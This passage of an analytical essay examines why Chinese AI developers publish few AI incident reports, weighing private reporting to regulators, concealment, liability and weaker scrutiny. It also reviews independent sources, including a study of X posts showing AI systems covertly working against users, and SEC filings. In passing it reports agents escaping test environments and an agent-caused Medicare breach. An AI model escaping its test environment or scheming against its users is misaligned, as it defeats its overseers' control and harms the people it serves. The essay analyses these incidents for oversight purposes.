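Chinese companies could be reporting incidents to their government without telling anyone else. Mengesha and colleagues did not list China among the jurisdictions with AI-specific incident reporting duties in May 2026, but broader Chinese rules could cover some cases. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers that find illegal content to correct the problem and report it to the authorities. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, generally give network operators four hours to report an incident whose damage reaches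 a set threshold.

Neither set of rules specifically covers an agent that escapes from a test and harms nobody. An attack that brought down a hospital's network would probably have to be reported, but one with minor direct effects, like the Medicare breach, might fall below the threshold. Officials can also ask a company what happened, and a company that depends on their approval has good reason to answer.

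Private incident reporting wouldn't be unique to China, since the EU's AI Office doesn't have to publish the notifications it receives either. Unlike with China, though, outsiders know that the EU's reporting rule exists and roughly what it covers.

If Chinese regulators receive incident reports, their later decisions may reflect them. China's internet regulator regularly updates its guidance on AI agents. A sudden requirement to isolate test environments in a particular way might suggest that a Chinese company's test environment had failed, though the regulators also read American companies' disclosures and could be responding to those.

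The new US–China channel could eventually carry some of this information abroad. Thorbecke questions how useful it will be, noting that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis.

Reporting incidents privately to a regulator matters a great deal for safety, even if the public learns nothing from it. A regulator that knows about an escape can order a fix and warn other developers. If only the company knows, its competitors may repeat the mistake.

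### Concealment

A company or government might also know about a serious incident and hide it from the victim, or from a regulator with a right to know. Reuters' review contains no direct evidence of this. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, and China's internet regulator and foreign ministry didn't respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Their silence is weak evidence of concealment, because companies and ministries often ignore journalists whether or not they have something to hide.

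The lack of leaks is also weaker evidence in China than it would be in the United States. AsiaOne notes that Chinese AI companies haven't faced the same public scrutiny as American ones, or the same calls for a slowdown from whistleblowing employees and senior executives. A hidden incident at an American company can become public in several ways, including through a newspaper's questions, as happened at Google. An employee in China who knew about one would have fewer people to tell, and would probably be more afraid to tell them.

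Liability gives companies another reason for caution. China's Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, according to an opinion described by Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Someone who is harmed must therefore prove that the provider was at fault. Official commentary adds that the provider's duty of care, relative to that of its users, rises with the AI system's autonomy. A detailed incident report could show that a provider knew about a weakness before it hurt anyone, but it could also help a careful provider prove that it responded properly, so the rule doesn't always discourage reporting.

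The evidence of concealment would be strongest if a Chinese company denied an attack by its agent when both the victim's logs and the company's own records showed it. Outsiders would seldom have both sets of records. More often they would have only the victim's, and couldn't easily tell whether the company was lying or had failed to notice the attack.

### Several small causes can produce a large silence

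These explanations can all be true at once, and their effects multiply. Suppose that if Chinese developers had matched OpenAI in every way, together they would have published 19 incidents, as OpenAI did. The table adds four differences one at a time. The size of each is invented, and the last column assumes that incidents are independent.

| Difference introduced | Published incidents expected | Chance of no published incidents |
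|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | Practically zero |
| Half as many hours of agent work | 9.5 | Less than 0.01% |
| Half as many incidents per hour | 4.75 | 0.9% |
| Developers notice half as many of their incidents | 2.4 | 9% |
| Developers publish one in five of those they would otherwise have published | 0.5 | 62% |

In the last row, complete silence is the most likely outcome even though about five incidents happened, or more if OpenAI missed or withheld some of its own. The last difference could come from private reporting, concealment or both, and a reader abroad can't tell which.

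Silence would be surprising without that last difference, so a habit of not publishing probably explains much of it, and SemiAnalysis' figures suggest that the habit exists. A lag in capability is also plausible, since Chinese regulators and a Chinese executive have both described one. A cover-up remains possible, but it isn't needed to explain what has been visible so far.

Of the four differences, only fewer incidents per hour would make Chinese AI safer for a given amount of work, so silence alone can't show that it is safer.

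### What independent lists add

Lists that don't depend on developers can reveal some of the missing incidents. *Scheming in the wild* describes a search of the social media site X for posts with transcripts or screenshots of AI systems covertly working against their users' wishes, or doing something that might be a precursor to it. The researchers collected more than 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. They scored the evidence in each promising post out of nine, kept those that scored at least five, and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

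The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole increase, since incidents still rose almost threefold relative to discussion. The remaining increase might reflect greater use of AI agents, which this comparison doesn't correct for.

This method finds incidents that a developer never noticed or chose not to publish, because the user has a copy of the conversation. A public link to a conversation is hard to fake because it leads to the chatbot company's own copy. Screenshots are easier to doctor, but they can capture agents working outside a chatbot, where links aren't available, so leaving them out would remove some of the most relevant cases.

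The search would almost certainly have missed the Medicare breach, since no ordinary user had a transcript of what OpenAI's agent was doing. Capture-recapture also can't estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between the 698 incidents and OpenAI's 19, because most incidents of the kind on one list had no chance of appearing on the other.

X is also a poor guide to what happens inside China, because the Chinese government blocks it and most people in China discuss AI on domestic platforms. A low number of Chinese incidents on X would partly reflect who can post there.

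*Whose Risks Count?* compares databases of AI incidents drawn from press reports with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Companies must disclose in these filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading investors. The paper covers 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that provided or used the AI systems involved. For 1,901 of the incidents, the company had made filings both before and after the incident.

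For half of those 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the type of risk involved for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the first type of risk in its filings but not the second.

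Companies disclosed fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents in their filings, or at most 38. American openness about AI incidents therefore comes largely from a few developers that published their own investigations, and most companies in this sample disclosed about as little in their filings as Chinese developers do in public. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies in the sample, because they may have described incidents on their websites, and many incidents were too small to matter to investors.

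Matching by type is also generous to companies, because a general warning that AI may produce harmful output counts as disclosure even if it mentions no specific event. Under the most lenient version of the test, which accepts a warning about any AI harm, companies still left 26% of incidents undisclosed.

These filings could give outsiders a second source on some Chinese companies. Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States must file there too, and these have included Alibaba and Baidu. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private and don't have to. The incident databases also contain few events that Chinese newspapers didn't cover. A Chinese company could appear to have disclosed everything because neither the filings nor the databases contained its incidents.

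The most useful new list of Chinese incidents would probably come from repeating the X search in Chinese on platforms such as Weibo. Researchers could count the results for each model, divide by estimates of its use, and compare Chinese users' experience with that of foreigners using the same models. Censors might remove some posts, but a program that collected new posts within minutes could save many of them first. A record of which posts later disappeared would be evidence of concealment.
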